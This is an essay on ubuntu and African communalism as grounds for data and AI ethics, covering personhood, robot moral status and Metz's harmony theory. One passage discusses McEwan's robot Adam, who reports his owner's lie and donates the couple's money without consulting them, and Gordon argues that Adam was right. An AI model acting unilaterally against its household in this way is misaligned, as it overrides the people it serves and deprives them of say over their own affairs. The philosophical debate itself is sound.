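# Ubuntu and African communalism as foundations for data and AI ethics

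## What ubuntu and African communalism are, and why data ethicists turned to them

Ubuntu is the Southern African moral view that people become fully human through their relations with others. The word means "humanness" in the Nguni languages, which include Zulu, Xhosa and Ndebele. People usually summarize ubuntu with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Ubuntu is the best-known case of African communalism, the view, found in many African traditions, that social ties and mutual duties are basic to moral life.

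Since about 2020, philosophers, computer scientists and policymakers have proposed ubuntu, and less often other communal traditions, as a foundation for data and AI ethics. They object that Africans had little part in writing the existing ethical frameworks, and that these frameworks focus on individuals rather than on the relationships between them.

### The saying, and three things people mean by ubuntu

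In English the saying looks like a tautology because it uses "person" in two senses. Molefe and Muade (2024), in *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, split it into parts. "A person" refers to a human being, *umuntu*, who has dignity simply by being human. "Is a person" refers to what that human being ought to become, someone with a humane character, shown in traits such as kindness, generosity and tolerance. "Through other persons" gives the means of developing that character, so on this reading the saying is advice about how to live.

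The saying can also be read as a statement of fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa*, which also gives the Shona version (*munhu munhu muvanhu*), quotes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz as saying that a person's identity depends on a community causally and even metaphysically. For instance, nobody learns to speak alone. The two readings need different support, because child psychology could confirm the factual one without showing how people should treat each other.

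The Nguni saying is often quoted with a second phrase, "I am because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." John Mbiti, a Kenyan theologian and philosopher, published it in 1969, and *Mbiti on Community in African Political Thought* (Adeate, 2023) treats it as the axiom of a communitarian philosophy. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposal for African schools, uses its opening words to sum up ubuntu. The phrase is now taken for a translation of the Nguni saying, but Mbiti was generalising about African societies, not explaining a Nguni word. Gade (2013), who traced the word ubuntu through written sources from 1846 onwards, found that writers first used the Nguni saying to explain it in the 1990s. Gade also found that, when asked what ubuntu is, some South Africans of African descent describe a moral quality that a person has, while others describe a philosophy, an ethic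 or a worldview according to which people are interconnected.

The word "ubuntu" may refer to a custom, a slogan or a theory, and an argument about data can go wrong by switching between these meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an example of the custom is that Korekore-Nyombwe hosts in northern Zimbabwe would give strangers water before the strangers asked for directions or a bed, because the hosts thought they had probably walked a long way.

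Politicians and brands use ubuntu as a slogan. Zimbabwe's rival parties made their 1987 unity accord in its name, and Archbishop Desmond Tutu credited it with the achievements of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid years. Old Dominion University's *Ubuntu* explains that a version of the Linux operating system was given the name to evoke the communal spirit of open-source software. A slogan can do a great deal of good, as Tutu's arguably did, without committing its user to anything in particular.

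Metz draws on Southern African worldviews to build a theory in which human beings have dignity because of their capacity to identify with others and act in solidarity with them, which Metz calls a capacity for community. On this theory, human rights violations are severe degradations of that capacity. Metz designed it to meet three common objections to ubuntu as a public morality: that it is vague, that it neglects individual freedom, and that it suits small traditional societies better than industrial ones. The theory commits Metz to claims that can be tested against counterexamples, a test that makes little sense for a practice such as giving a stranger water.

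Philosophers disagree about how far the theory of ubuntu departs from the custom. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *African Ethics*, distinguishes the morality people live by from philosophers' reflection on it, but holds that the reflection mostly clarifies that morality without changing it much. Praeg sees a wider gap in *A Report on Ubuntu* (2014). He writes "ubuntu" for the living practice and "Ubuntu" for its postcolonial articulation as philosophy, which he regards as a product of both local needs and global expectations. Metz, reviewing the book in the Mail & Guardian (*What do we mean when we speak of ubuntu?*, 2014), describes this as local content in a global form. Molefe and Muade use the capital differently, writing "Ubuntu" for African moral philosophy and "ubuntu" for the virtue. Praeg's view seems more accurate for data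 ethics, because no inherited custom covers training data and anyone who applies ubuntu to it has to interpret it.

### Other traditions that data ethicists cite

Ubuntu dominates this literature more than some of its contributors would like. In *African Data Ethics*, a synthesis of 50 documents, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) complain that data ethicists from outside Africa too rarely engage with any other African philosophy, and they name five further ideas.

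*Onipa*, a word in the Akan language of Ghana, means both a human being and a person in a moral sense, so Akan speakers may say that someone cruel or selfish "is not a person". *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Akan philosophers disagree about how literally to take the remark. *Iwa*, in Yoruba, means both character and morality; to judge people morally is to judge their iwa. *Omenala* is the Igbo term for a community's customs and traditions. *Ujamaa*, Swahili for familyhood, is what Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, called a form of African socialism in 1962. *Medemer*, from Ethiopia, means coming together or synergy.

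These are different sorts of thing: two words for moral standing, a word for custom, a state programme and an ideal of cooperation. Barrett and colleagues draw a lesson for data from each. For example, they infer from omenala that the rules for data should fit existing social structures, and from medemer that data sharing should balance individual autonomy with collective benefit. Some of these inferences need extra premises. They write that iwa favours communal benefit over individual gain, but the word refers to the quality of an individual's character, so deriving a rule about data from it also requires a premise about what good character is. Ujamaa raises a different problem because it was policy as well as philosophy. Metz remarks in the Mail & Guardian that nearly everyone, including the philosopher-statesmen, agrees that the societies run on such ideas did not turn out well, even for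 their poorest members. Praeg blames a rigid ideology, while others blame the pressure of the global economy. Gade notes that ujamaa was among the fashionable topics in African philosophy in the 1960s and 1970s, and that ubuntu took that place only later.

"African" in this literature usually means Sub-Saharan. Barrett and colleagues adopt this usage in a footnote. Metz (2015) also adopts it in *African Ethics*, a survey that leaves out most work in French. Even so, the word covers hundreds of peoples. Gyekye defends it modestly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that the values of Akan ethics recur, with variations, in other African societies, though Akan ethics is not a miniature of African ethics as a whole. He adds that neither is unique among the world's ethical systems.

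### Data ethics and the charge of individualism

Data ethics deals with the moral principles for collecting, processing, storing and using data. AI ethics deals with the moral principles for designing and using AI systems. The two overlap heavily because developers train most AI systems on data that people have produced.

Much of the work in both fields follows principlism, which bases ethics on a short list of general principles. The model comes from biomedical ethics, which has four: autonomy (respect people's own choices), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly). In *Grounding Information Systems Values in Ubuntu Business Ethics*, Kroeze (2025) considers all four relevant to software. Writers on AI have their own lists, which converge on fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and inclusivity, according to *Towards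 an Ethical AI Curriculum*. Such lists don't specify whose autonomy or whose good is at stake, and critics argue that in practice it is nearly always the individual's.

These critics object that the dominant frameworks treat the individual as more fundamental than social relations. In Praeg's description, a liberal society assumes that autonomous individuals come first and enter into social relations by a voluntary calculation of self-interest. The critics are not accusing the frameworks of selfishness. Kroeze points out that when principles conflict, mainstream computing ethics puts the public interest ahead of individuals and firms.

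A hypothetical case makes the charge easier to judge. A company wants speech recognition for a language with 40,000 speakers, nearly all of them in one district. It recruits 300 speakers, explains the project to each, collects their signed consent forms, pays for every hour of recording and strips the names from the files. Its model learns the sounds, word order and accent that the speakers share, so the finished product works for all 40,000. A government or a call centre could also use it to identify callers who speak the language, including people who never recorded a word.

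An ethicist of the dominant school would begin with the data subject, the identifiable individual whom a piece of data is about. Here there are 300 data subjects, and the other 39,700 speakers appear nowhere in the files. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a liberal model in which privacy is a personal right to control access to one's data, and consent is a discrete transaction that makes the collection legitimate. Under this model, a neighbour who was not recorded is not asked for consent, even if she objects to the whole project. Rights also belong to individuals, so one of the 300 might have her own recordings deleted, but that would leave the model trained on them almost unchanged. A utilitarian, who judges an action by the total welfare it produces, does better by counting all 40,000 speakers, but still counts each one separately. Relationships between the company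 and the community, or among the community's members, matter only so far as they make some individual better or worse off.

Kroeze sets out a table with communal consent on one side and individual consent on the other, but warns that the two columns exaggerate the contrast and that real positions lie along a spectrum. The difference is mainly one of emphasis. Western ethics has relatively little to offer on immediate communities, while ubuntu has relatively little to offer on society at large. In the speech case, attention to the 40,000 could lead to neglect of people in the next district, whose own language might benefit from the same technology.

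### Two reasons for turning to African thought

One reason data ethicists turned to ubuntu is that African voices were missing from AI ethics. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, reports that the recent comprehensive surveys of AI ethics initiatives found none from African actors, although African governments and the African Union have published their own AI strategies. Many scholars see this as an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term, distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, listeners find speakers less credible because of who they are. In hermeneutical injustice, structural barriers keep a group from the shared concepts it needs to make sense of its experience and contribute to common knowledge. Yilma thinks the complaint is mainly about testimonial injustice, that others discount African ideas because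 they are African. The surveys alone cannot establish this, since African initiatives might be missing for several reasons, including money.

The other reason is that relational ethics, which grounds right and wrong in relationships, may help people identify harms that are not apparent in an ethics of separate individuals. In Yilma's account of ubuntu, people become persons through good relations with others and must actively seek harmony with their community. On the Western view, as Yilma presents it, they need only respect other people's rights. If the ubuntu view is correct, the company in the speech case could honour every signed form and still do wrong.

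Writers on ubuntu and AI often do not separate these two reasons, yet either could be sound without the other. If African philosophers had sat on every committee from the start and endorsed the same familiar principles, nobody could complain of exclusion, but the relational criticism of those principles would be as strong or weak as it is now. That criticism does not even depend on an African source, since Afrika Techno Policy finds much the same criticism in feminist ethics. If instead the relational criticism fails because individual rights, properly worked out, cover every harm in question, it was still unjust to ignore African thinkers. That injustice entitles their ideas to a serious hearing, which may still end in rejection.

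The remedies also differ. Exclusion calls for participation, which has to include the Africans who think ubuntu doesn't suit an urban, multicultural society. If the principles have a gap, they need to be improved, no matter who does it. Yilma's position shows that the two problems can be separated. In the article, Yilma treats the epistemic injustice as widely accepted, doubts that ubuntu is clear enough to remedy it, and asks African institutions to define an African AI ethics.

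The two reasons overlap in places. Barrett and colleagues observe that the people who decide how to limit the harms of data science rarely suffer those harms, while African data workers often face exploitation and outsiders own and manage many of the systems deployed in African communities. People who suffer these harms notice things that others miss. But what they notice, such as unsafe working conditions, may already count as a wrong under any theory of individual rights. In that case, hearing from them adds facts without requiring new principles. Hermeneutical injustice links the two reasons more closely. If "data subject" is the only term available, a community that feels wronged as a community cannot state its grievance. But this charge assumes that such a grievance exists, which proponents of the relational criticism still have to prove.

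The speech case can test whether relational ethics identifies a harm that individualist frameworks miss. A defender of those frameworks can fairly reply that surveillance of the 39,700 violates the rights of each of them, and that their losses belong in any honest sum of welfare. These replies answer much of the criticism, so the test has to leave those harms out. Suppose that nobody uses the model for surveillance and no speaker is worse off, but the company has taken 300 private agreements as permission to build on a language that 40,000 people, and their parents before them, made and kept alive together. Someone who still sees a wrong there has to say what it is and to whom the company did it. If every answer is a list of individual grievances, relational ethics has supplied new terms but has not identified a new harm.

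## Personhood as something achieved through community

Many defenders of ubuntu would answer that the 40,000 speakers were never separate individuals, so a list of individual grievances must leave something out. "Never separate" can mean three different things, which writers on ubuntu often conflate.

The factual reading of the ubuntu saying contains two claims. The causal claim is that other people shape us. The identity claim is that a person's relations are part of what that person is, so with a different family, language and village, they would be somebody else. The moral reading contains the achievement claim, that people become persons in the full sense through good relations with others, and that some never do. Philosophers call this achievement normative personhood.

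Someone can accept one of these claims and deny the others. Nearly everyone, including most liberals, accepts the causal claim. The identity claim is contentious metaphysics and has no moral content, since a gangster's relationships are as much a part of him as a midwife's are of her. The achievement claim is a moral ideal, which people can hold while believing that each person is a separate individual.

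Afrika Techno Policy objects that writers often invoke ubuntu without changing their analysis. One reason may be that the analysis rarely needs a theory of the person. A common relational criticism of data law is that data about one person affects others, which would be true even if relationships played no part in making people who they are. The causal claim adds that a system which damages families, schools or languages also damages the people who grow up in them, and a liberal can agree. The identity claim matters for a stronger charge, that a company which misuses a language wrongs its speakers by changing who they are. That charge still requires an explanation of why the change is a wrong. The achievement claim bears mainly on the company's staff, because it sets a standard for what sort of people they should be, with duties that go beyond collecting signed forms.

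To determine whom the company has to protect, a data ethic also needs an account of moral status, that is, of who counts morally and how much. It should protect a speaker who is a bad neighbour as fully as a good one.

### Menkiti and Gyekye

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti combined the identity claim and the achievement claim in a 1984 essay that is the starting point for much of the later debate. He took Mbiti's "I am because we are" to mean that the communal world takes precedence over individual life histories. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* explains that this "we" is a fused whole, not a sum of individuals. Menkiti inferred that the community defines the person, whereas Western philosophers look for an "isolated static quality" such as rationality, will or memory. In his view, a newborn is not yet a person but becomes one by degrees as it takes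 on the obligations that go with its place in the community, and it may fail to become one.

As evidence that personhood is achieved, Menkiti noted that English and many other languages call a baby "it", and that African communities bury elders with elaborate ritual but mourn small children quietly. Menkiti also held that the community includes its ancestors, who continue to exist in this world. *The arc of personhood* defends that belief by appealing to Kant, who thought morality requires belief in an immortal soul. If Menkiti is right about ancestors, the dead parents who kept the language alive may also have a claim in the speech case.

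*Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002) rejects both pieces of Menkiti's evidence. Akan uses the same pronoun for every living thing, so by Menkiti's reasoning the oldest man in the village would not be a person either. The scale of a funeral reflects what the dead person achieved and contributed, so not every elder gets a grand one. Akan parents restrain their grief for a dead child because they believe that too much grief could make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be reborn.

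Gyekye mainly argues that someone must already exist in order to acquire anything, and that people acquire habits, character and social status rather than personhood. Neighbours may call a man useless if he never marries and achieves little, but he has only failed to gain status and is as much a person as before. Even Akan speakers who say that a cruel man "is not a person" assume that he could behave better, since people don't blame a creature for selfishness if it can't act otherwise. Gyekye adds that Menkiti's own account depends on a static quality. If carrying out obligations turns a child into a person by maturing its ethical sense, then persons are defined by a capacity for moral judgement, which a community can train but not create.

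Gyekye builds moderate communitarianism from this. He agrees with Menkiti that the community comes first in one respect. The Akan maxim that one tree does not make a forest suggests that communities derive from individuals, but Gyekye thinks the analogy fails because a child, unlike a tree, cannot grow alone. But he insists that the community only partly constitutes the person. People also reason and choose, so they can judge the customs they grew up with and sometimes reject them. If they could not, customs would never change. Gyekye contrasts this view with radical communitarianism, which puts the community before individual rights. He finds the radical version in Menkiti and in the African socialism of Nyerere, Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor.

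The case for rights rests on dignity. An Akan maxim holds that all people are children of God and nobody is a child of the earth, while Kant derived human dignity from reason without appealing to God. Gyekye also makes the practical argument that a community that suppressed its members' rights would lose the benefit of their talents and so "saw off the branch" on which it sits.

In this chapter, Gyekye gives duties priority over rights and allows the community to override some rights occasionally for its own good, although moderate communitarianism supposedly gives the community and individual rights equal weight. Suppose the speakers' elders endorse the recording project and one woman refuses to take part. A radical communitarian could let the elders' decision settle the matter. Gyekye would recognise her right to refuse, but he gives no test for when the common good outweighs it, so she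 can't know how far it protects her. Liberals can fairly say that moderate and radical communitarianism differ less than their names suggest.

Menkiti's defenders argue instead that duties come first in African thought and that Gyekye adopted a Western method by deriving rights from human nature. This objection seems weaker to me than the liberal one, because the origin of an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Gyekye admits that it is unclear which version of communitarianism, if either, African traditions contain.

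### Whether graded personhood ranks people

If personhood comes in degrees, some people seem to have less of it, and critics worry most about people with mental disabilities. The usual defence is that "person" has two moral uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which the Zambian president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person", meaning that she had an excellent character. Wareham (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, calls this maximal personhood and contrasts it with minimal personhood, the threshold at which a being has full moral status, including a right to life. Wareham knows of nobody who makes full moral status depend on excellent character, and adds that people have strong duties under African theories to help those who fall short.

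In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) write that on many African accounts human beings can fail to become persons and so lack full moral status, which varies with the quality of their relationships. They attribute this view to Gyekye among others, although he denies in his own chapter that failure diminishes anyone's personhood. They add that a human being who is not a person remains an object of moral concern, but this is still a lower status, and people could have it through no fault of their own. Jecker and colleagues reject Metz's appeal to "normal" human relating because it suggests a bias against disabled people, yet someone who finds it very hard to relate to others would also do badly by their standard. Gyekye's account also leaves a gap, because he counts infants as persons on the grounds that they will develop moral judgement, which doesn't help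 adults who never will.

With data, a government could literally rank its citizens by scoring them on neighbourliness, and could claim that the scores measure what it owes them. A data ethic is safest if it uses maximal personhood to judge the people who hold the data, and minimal personhood to decide what those people owe everyone else.

### Mhlambi's argument from rationality to surveillance

Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard, applied relational personhood to AI in the paper "From Rationality to Relationality" (2020). The argument has roughly these steps:

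1. Western thought made rationality the measure of personhood.
2. People whom the powerful considered less rational therefore counted as less than full persons, and this helped to produce colonialism, racism and sexism.
3. AI automates the same ideal of rationality, and it learns from data that those hierarchies have shaped.
4. Rationality without the context that comes from knowing other people leads to discrimination, and to surveillance that treats people as data points.

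The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper, *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), gives its conclusion that the harms of AI, particularly of automated decisions, are essentially violations of ubuntu's relational personhood.

The historical premise is true of an important strand of Western philosophy, but too broad as a description of Western thought in general. Kant based the standing of persons on their capacity to reason about how to act. Jecker and colleagues list the groups that suffered when people equated personhood with intellect and autonomy, including women, non-white people and people with cognitive impairments. But Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that a being matters morally if it can suffer, whether or not it can reason. The premise also draws too sharp a contrast with African thought, since Gyekye counts rationality among the essential attributes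 of a person.

It is also doubtful how much of the exclusion the standard itself caused. People who used it to exclude women and colonised peoples had to add the false claim that these groups reasoned badly. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft denied that claim about women and used the same standard to argue for their rights. But the standard excludes infants and people with severe cognitive impairments even when no one makes false claims about them. Mhlambi's case for replacing it is strongest for these two groups, though Menkiti's relational standard also excludes newborns.

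The causal premise that AI does harm because it automates rationality has less support. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down applicants from one township, a model trained on their decisions will probably turn them down too. In a talk abstract from the University of Toronto's *Ethics of AI in Context*, Mhlambi connects rationality with machine learning's "uncritical imitation of social patterns". But copying loan officers is not much like the reflective reasoning that Kant admired, and the model would copy them just as closely if the bank's founders had all believed in ubuntu.

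Another, simpler explanation for surveillance is that firms can sell predictions of what people will do. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), a digest of Mhlambi's paper, itself compares the search for new data to the search for new markets during Britain's industrial revolution. The digest also objects that surveillance separates individuals from their communities. Some of it does, but police and advertisers often study who calls whom, which means they are watching the relations between people. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, also sees a threat to relational values and human dignity but traces it to companies' motives for adopting AI, which seems more plausible.

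Mhlambi's conclusion could hold without the causal premise, because an act can violate a relationship whatever its cause. In Wright's account, personhood depends on serving social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages these, for instance through a biased algorithm, becomes "not a person" until they regain that standing. So when the bank discriminates, its managers lose personhood in this sense, not the rejected applicants. This is a severe judgement of the managers, but it explains less about what the bank owed the applicants. For that, Mhlambi relies on human dignity, which liberal frameworks also recognise.

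### Whether a machine could become a person

Wright's digest allows that a machine might also gain or lose personhood depending on how it serves a community. If personhood comes from relationships, a robot or chatbot with enough of the right ones might qualify as a person.

Wareham uses Metz's theory of the capacity for community to examine minimal personhood. In this theory, a full person can be both the subject and the object of communal relationships with human beings. Subjects think of themselves and others as "we" and care how the others' lives go. Objects are beings that typical humans could identify with and care about, so dogs might rank above mice. Wareham thinks robots could easily be objects of these relationships, since audiences feel for the artificial characters in *Blade Runner* and people already treat robots as companions.

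It is harder to show that a robot could be a subject. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a computer that appears to understand is only simulating understanding, and a robot that appears to care could likewise be only simulating care. Wareham replies that denying moral status to a being that deserves it is worse than granting it to one that doesn't. He adds that an unthinking device could not pass for human in practice, because it would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe.

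The point about storage is out of date, because chatbots hold long, sympathetic conversations without any such store. They compute each reply from patterns in their training data. A convincing appearance of care is therefore weak evidence of care, whatever the truth about a chatbot's inner life. The argument from caution still holds, but mistakes may do more harm than they did with cats, because a company could profit from its product's rights.

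*Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* disputes Wareham's conclusion on the ground that robots have no interests or subjective experience. A robot can stand in for a sick colleague, but the colleague can do nothing comparable for the robot, so the solidarity is one-sided.

Jecker and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the requirement of experience. They take their cases from two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a robot companion to a sick girl, Josie, and becomes a loyal and much-loved member of the household. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, a couple, Charlie and Miranda, live with Adam, a sentient robot with a brilliant mind and strict morals. Adam discovers that Miranda lied in court to convict the man who had raped her best friend, and he reports her. He also donates the money he has earned for the couple,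 who were hoping to buy a home and adopt a boy, and Charlie destroys him with a hammer.

Jecker and colleagues conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. On their account, communing with others and having pro-social virtues such as loyalty and generosity are together necessary and sufficient for personhood. A utilitarian would count Adam as a person because he is sentient, and a Kantian would because he also reasons morally. To show that sentience is unnecessary, they cite the duties that African communities recognise towards ancestors, which last as long as the community's ties with them do. Their claim that Adam could not form close ties is less convincing, because in their own retelling Charlie and Miranda later miss him and agree that he cared for them in his own way.

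Other things being equal, Jecker and colleagues would save any human before any robot, including Klara and even an imaginary robot that was better at relationships than we are. They would, however, save Klara before Hitler. They see the same preference for humans among American soldiers in Iraq, who gave bomb-disposal robots medals and funerals but readily sent them to deal with bombs.

Gordon (2022) asks in *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* whether that account is a step back. Gordon is inclined to grant personhood to robots like those in the novels, though only in the distant future, and thinks that Adam clearly qualifies. In Gordon's view, Adam was right to report the lie told in court because such lying is wrong, and the family suffered because they failed to see this. Gordon argues that if Adam cannot count as a person under ubuntu, the framework is "deeply wrong". Gordon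 also finds it arbitrary to prefer the human when a human and a robot score equally well.

Jecker and colleagues (2022), in *Two Steps Forward*, reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty, while Adam deliberately caused his family grief without first discussing it with them. They also strengthen Miranda's excuse by calling the man a murderer, whereas in their original article the friend killed herself. The point about discussion is the best part of the reply because it identifies something Adam could have done differently. But an engineer might learn that the speech company is selling its model to the police, argue with her colleagues for months and finally go to a newspaper. Her colleagues despise her and her family loses its income. If personhood depends on fitting into a community, she is now less of a person than before. On Gyekye's view, she has used her capacity to step back and judge her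 community, which is part of being a person. Gyekye's view seems better, and it counts in Adam's favour too.

Jecker and colleagues respond to the charge of arbitrariness by saying that they prefer humans because they are human themselves, and that aliens might reasonably choose otherwise. This makes the preference a kind of loyalty, like preferring one's family. Their response doesn't answer Sætra's argument in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021) that relational theories are presented as moving beyond human-centredness but bring it back in a new form, because they base a robot's standing on how humans relate to it.

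Companion chatbots make this dependence on human feeling a practical problem. If kind behaviour and human affection were enough for personhood, a company could manufacture persons by designing products that people grow fond of. Jecker and colleagues concede that profit influences robot design and answer that designers should do better, but that doesn't settle the status of an affectionate product already on sale. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, criticise existing standards, including relational ones, and propose the continuity of a relationship as the test. Many chatbots would presumably do badly on it because a company can retire or retrain one overnight, but a robot's moral status would then depend partly on the company's product policy.

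*The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism* (2024) applies Afro-communitarian personhood both to machines that can reason morally and to humans who use technology to enhance their moral capacities. In either case, someone might install a virtue ready-made, which makes it hard to call that virtue an achievement. Parents also instil kindness, but a grown child can question what they taught her and keep it or drop it. A robot that could do the same would have a much stronger claim to personhood than one that was merely lovable.

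In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) asks how robots fit into a culture. Following Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in a way of life, he argues that robots do too. A robot that serves coffee without following the local customs has failed at serving coffee. It might also introduce a new custom, slightly changing the culture. Coeckelbergh warns Western writers, himself included, against romanticising ubuntu as one fixed thing, and notes that African cities already mix communal and individualist ways of living. For the 40,000 speakers, his approach would mean asking whether a voice assistant greets elders properly and how greetings change once children learn them from it. Designers could find out by watching people use it, but they would also need a standard of right action to judge whether a change in the custom was for the better.

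## Harmony as a standard of right action

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who moved to South Africa in 1999, has proposed harmony as a standard of right action. He wanted a single principle to identify what all right actions have in common, based on African values and precise enough to compare with Western theories such as utilitarianism. His 2007 version, as quoted by Anthony Oyowe, is that "an action is right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord".

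Metz explains how he arrived at it in a revised version of the article, which appears in Isaac Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). He begins with twelve moral judgements that a good theory should explain. Africans and Westerners share six of them, for example that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, to break promises for small gains or to discriminate by race. The other six, which are more common in Africa, are that it is wrong to settle policy while people still dissent, to make retribution the main aim of punishment, to create wealth mainly by competing, to distribute it by individual rights instead of need, to ignore other people and communal customs, and to fail to marry and have children. Metz illustrates the judgement about ignoring people with a study of nuns in one convent. After the day's chores and prayers, the German nuns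 went on knitting and sewing while the African nuns sat and talked, and each group thought the other morally lacking.

Metz then tests six readings of ubuntu against the list. If right actions are those that increase welfare, racial discrimination would be acceptable whenever it secretly made people better off on the whole. Adding individual rights, as Gyekye does, solves this problem but doesn't explain why consensus or tradition should matter when they are inefficient. Metz thinks the most common reading is self-realization, on which people should develop their own humanity through good relationships. But someone who needs a kidney has to stay alive to keep developing, so this reading seems to permit killing to get one. Even with a ban on killing, the basic reason to help others would be that it makes the helper a better person, when the better reason is surely that it helps them. Metz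 thinks only harmony explains all twelve judgements.

### Identity and solidarity

Harmony, in this theory, combines sharing a way of life, which Metz calls "identity", with caring for one another's quality of life, which he calls "solidarity". The fullest definitions come from his 2022 book, which Woodard summarizes in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we", enjoy belonging together, and coordinate what they do for each other's sake. They show solidarity when they pay attention to each other's goals, sympathize, and act out of compassion to improve each other's lives. Improving someone's life includes helping them become a better person as well as a happier one.

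Neither part of harmony is enough alone. Members of the National Party, which enforced apartheid in South Africa, had a strong sense of "we", but Metz denies that anyone outside the party had a duty to promote it, and thinks its members probably had a duty to dissolve it. As the opposite case, he imagines two strangers in separate rooms, each with a button that sends the other a meal or some money. They may keep pressing the buttons out of kindness, but they have no common project. A company that gave the 40,000 speakers a free medical translator without ever talking to them would be in a similar position, because it would be helping them without working with them.

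### From promoting harmony to respecting a capacity

Like utilitarianism, a principle of producing harmony can seem to justify harming innocent people. Metz borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which a mob will kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames and executes one. If the town would be calmer and friendlier afterwards, Metz's 2007 principle seems to require the execution. Metz recognized the problem and wrote that the theory needed a restriction against using division and ill-will to create identity and solidarity.

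Metz's *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) makes the restriction on sacrificing individuals part of its basic principle. Metz now gives the highest value to the capacity for community, which he treats as the basis of human dignity, and an action is right if it respects individuals as beings with that capacity. Woodard describes this as honouring a value instead of promoting it. Promoting harmony can mean sacrificing one person's relationships for more harmony elsewhere, whereas honouring the capacity requires treating everyone who has it in certain ways, regardless of the total harmony produced. A sheriff may not frame an innocent man, for example, even to keep the peace. People must not damage anyone's capacity for community, and they have positive duties to form relationships and help others form them.

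The change also protects people with few relationships. A hermit has the same capacity as a popular grandmother, because the capacity is part of human nature, however often someone uses it. The change also allows for conflict. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), a reply to critics, Metz discusses a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them from killing a woman they have targeted for her ethnicity. The shooting is hardly harmonious, but it respects the woman, and Metz adds that anger at the attackers can be a sign of good character.

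Woodard doubts that the capacity can support so much. People usually value a capacity for what it produces, as they value eyesight because it lets them see. If good relationships make the capacity valuable, Metz seems to have returned to a theory about producing them. If they don't, it is unclear why the capacity should matter more than anything else. Woodard also points out that two people could use it to keep up a toxic relationship that makes everyone miserable, and asks what rules this out. Metz could answer that misery fails the test of solidarity, which seems right, but then the account of a good relationship rules it out, a role he assigns to the capacity. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz derives people's moral status from a property they have, even though he denies that moral conclusions follow from metaphysical premises.

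### Four arguments against utility-maximizing AI

Metz turned to AI in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter in Beatrice Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He argues against programming machines to do whatever is likely to produce the most well-being, an approach he thinks appeals to engineers partly because they can quantify it. He treats the machines as tools, so the duties fall on the people who make them. Each of his four arguments takes a value he considers widespread in African ethics and describes a case where maximizing well-being would violate it. None of them relies on the harmony principle, so readers can accept the arguments and still reject his theory.

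The chapter is about act-utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own results. A footnote sets aside rule-utilitarianism, which judges actions by the rules that would have the best results if generally followed. The two differ little for software, because a programmer who chooses how a car will behave is choosing a rule for every car that runs the program. Even an act-utilitarian programmer therefore has to consider what will happen when the public learns of that rule.

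This matters most for the argument from human dignity. Suppose a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Metz holds that the pedestrian's right to life forbids this, even though it would save two lives at the expense of one. A utilitarian can reply that if cars behaved this way, people would be afraid to walk near roads, and that this fear would do more harm than the rare rescue would do good. Metz blocks a similar reply about the sheriff by supposing that nobody ever finds out, but that is hard to suppose of a million cars. The utilitarian therefore reaches the right verdict, but for a reason that has little to do with the pedestrian's right to life.

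Metz's explanation is also incomplete. He grants that a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one should apparently swerve towards the one. In both cases the victim is simply in the way, not a means to anything. Respect for dignity therefore needs a further principle to distinguish the cases, perhaps that creating a new danger is worse than redirecting an existing one.

The argument from group rights begins with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives rights to whole peoples, including a right to resist domination. Metz imagines foreign powers that enslave a small African people to mine minerals for much larger economies. If enough foreigners gained, a utilitarian weapons system would support the slavers. Utilitarians would answer that the slaves suffer terribly while each consumer gains only a slightly cheaper phone, and that buying the minerals would be better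 for almost everybody. But this answer makes the wrongness of slavery depend on the number of consumers, which is a serious fault. The case does not establish that groups have rights of their own, because slavery already violates the rights of every individual slave. Metz says he doesn't need to settle that question to refute utilitarianism. The example of the speech-recognition company is a better test of whether groups have such rights, since the company takes something from a people without injuring anyone.

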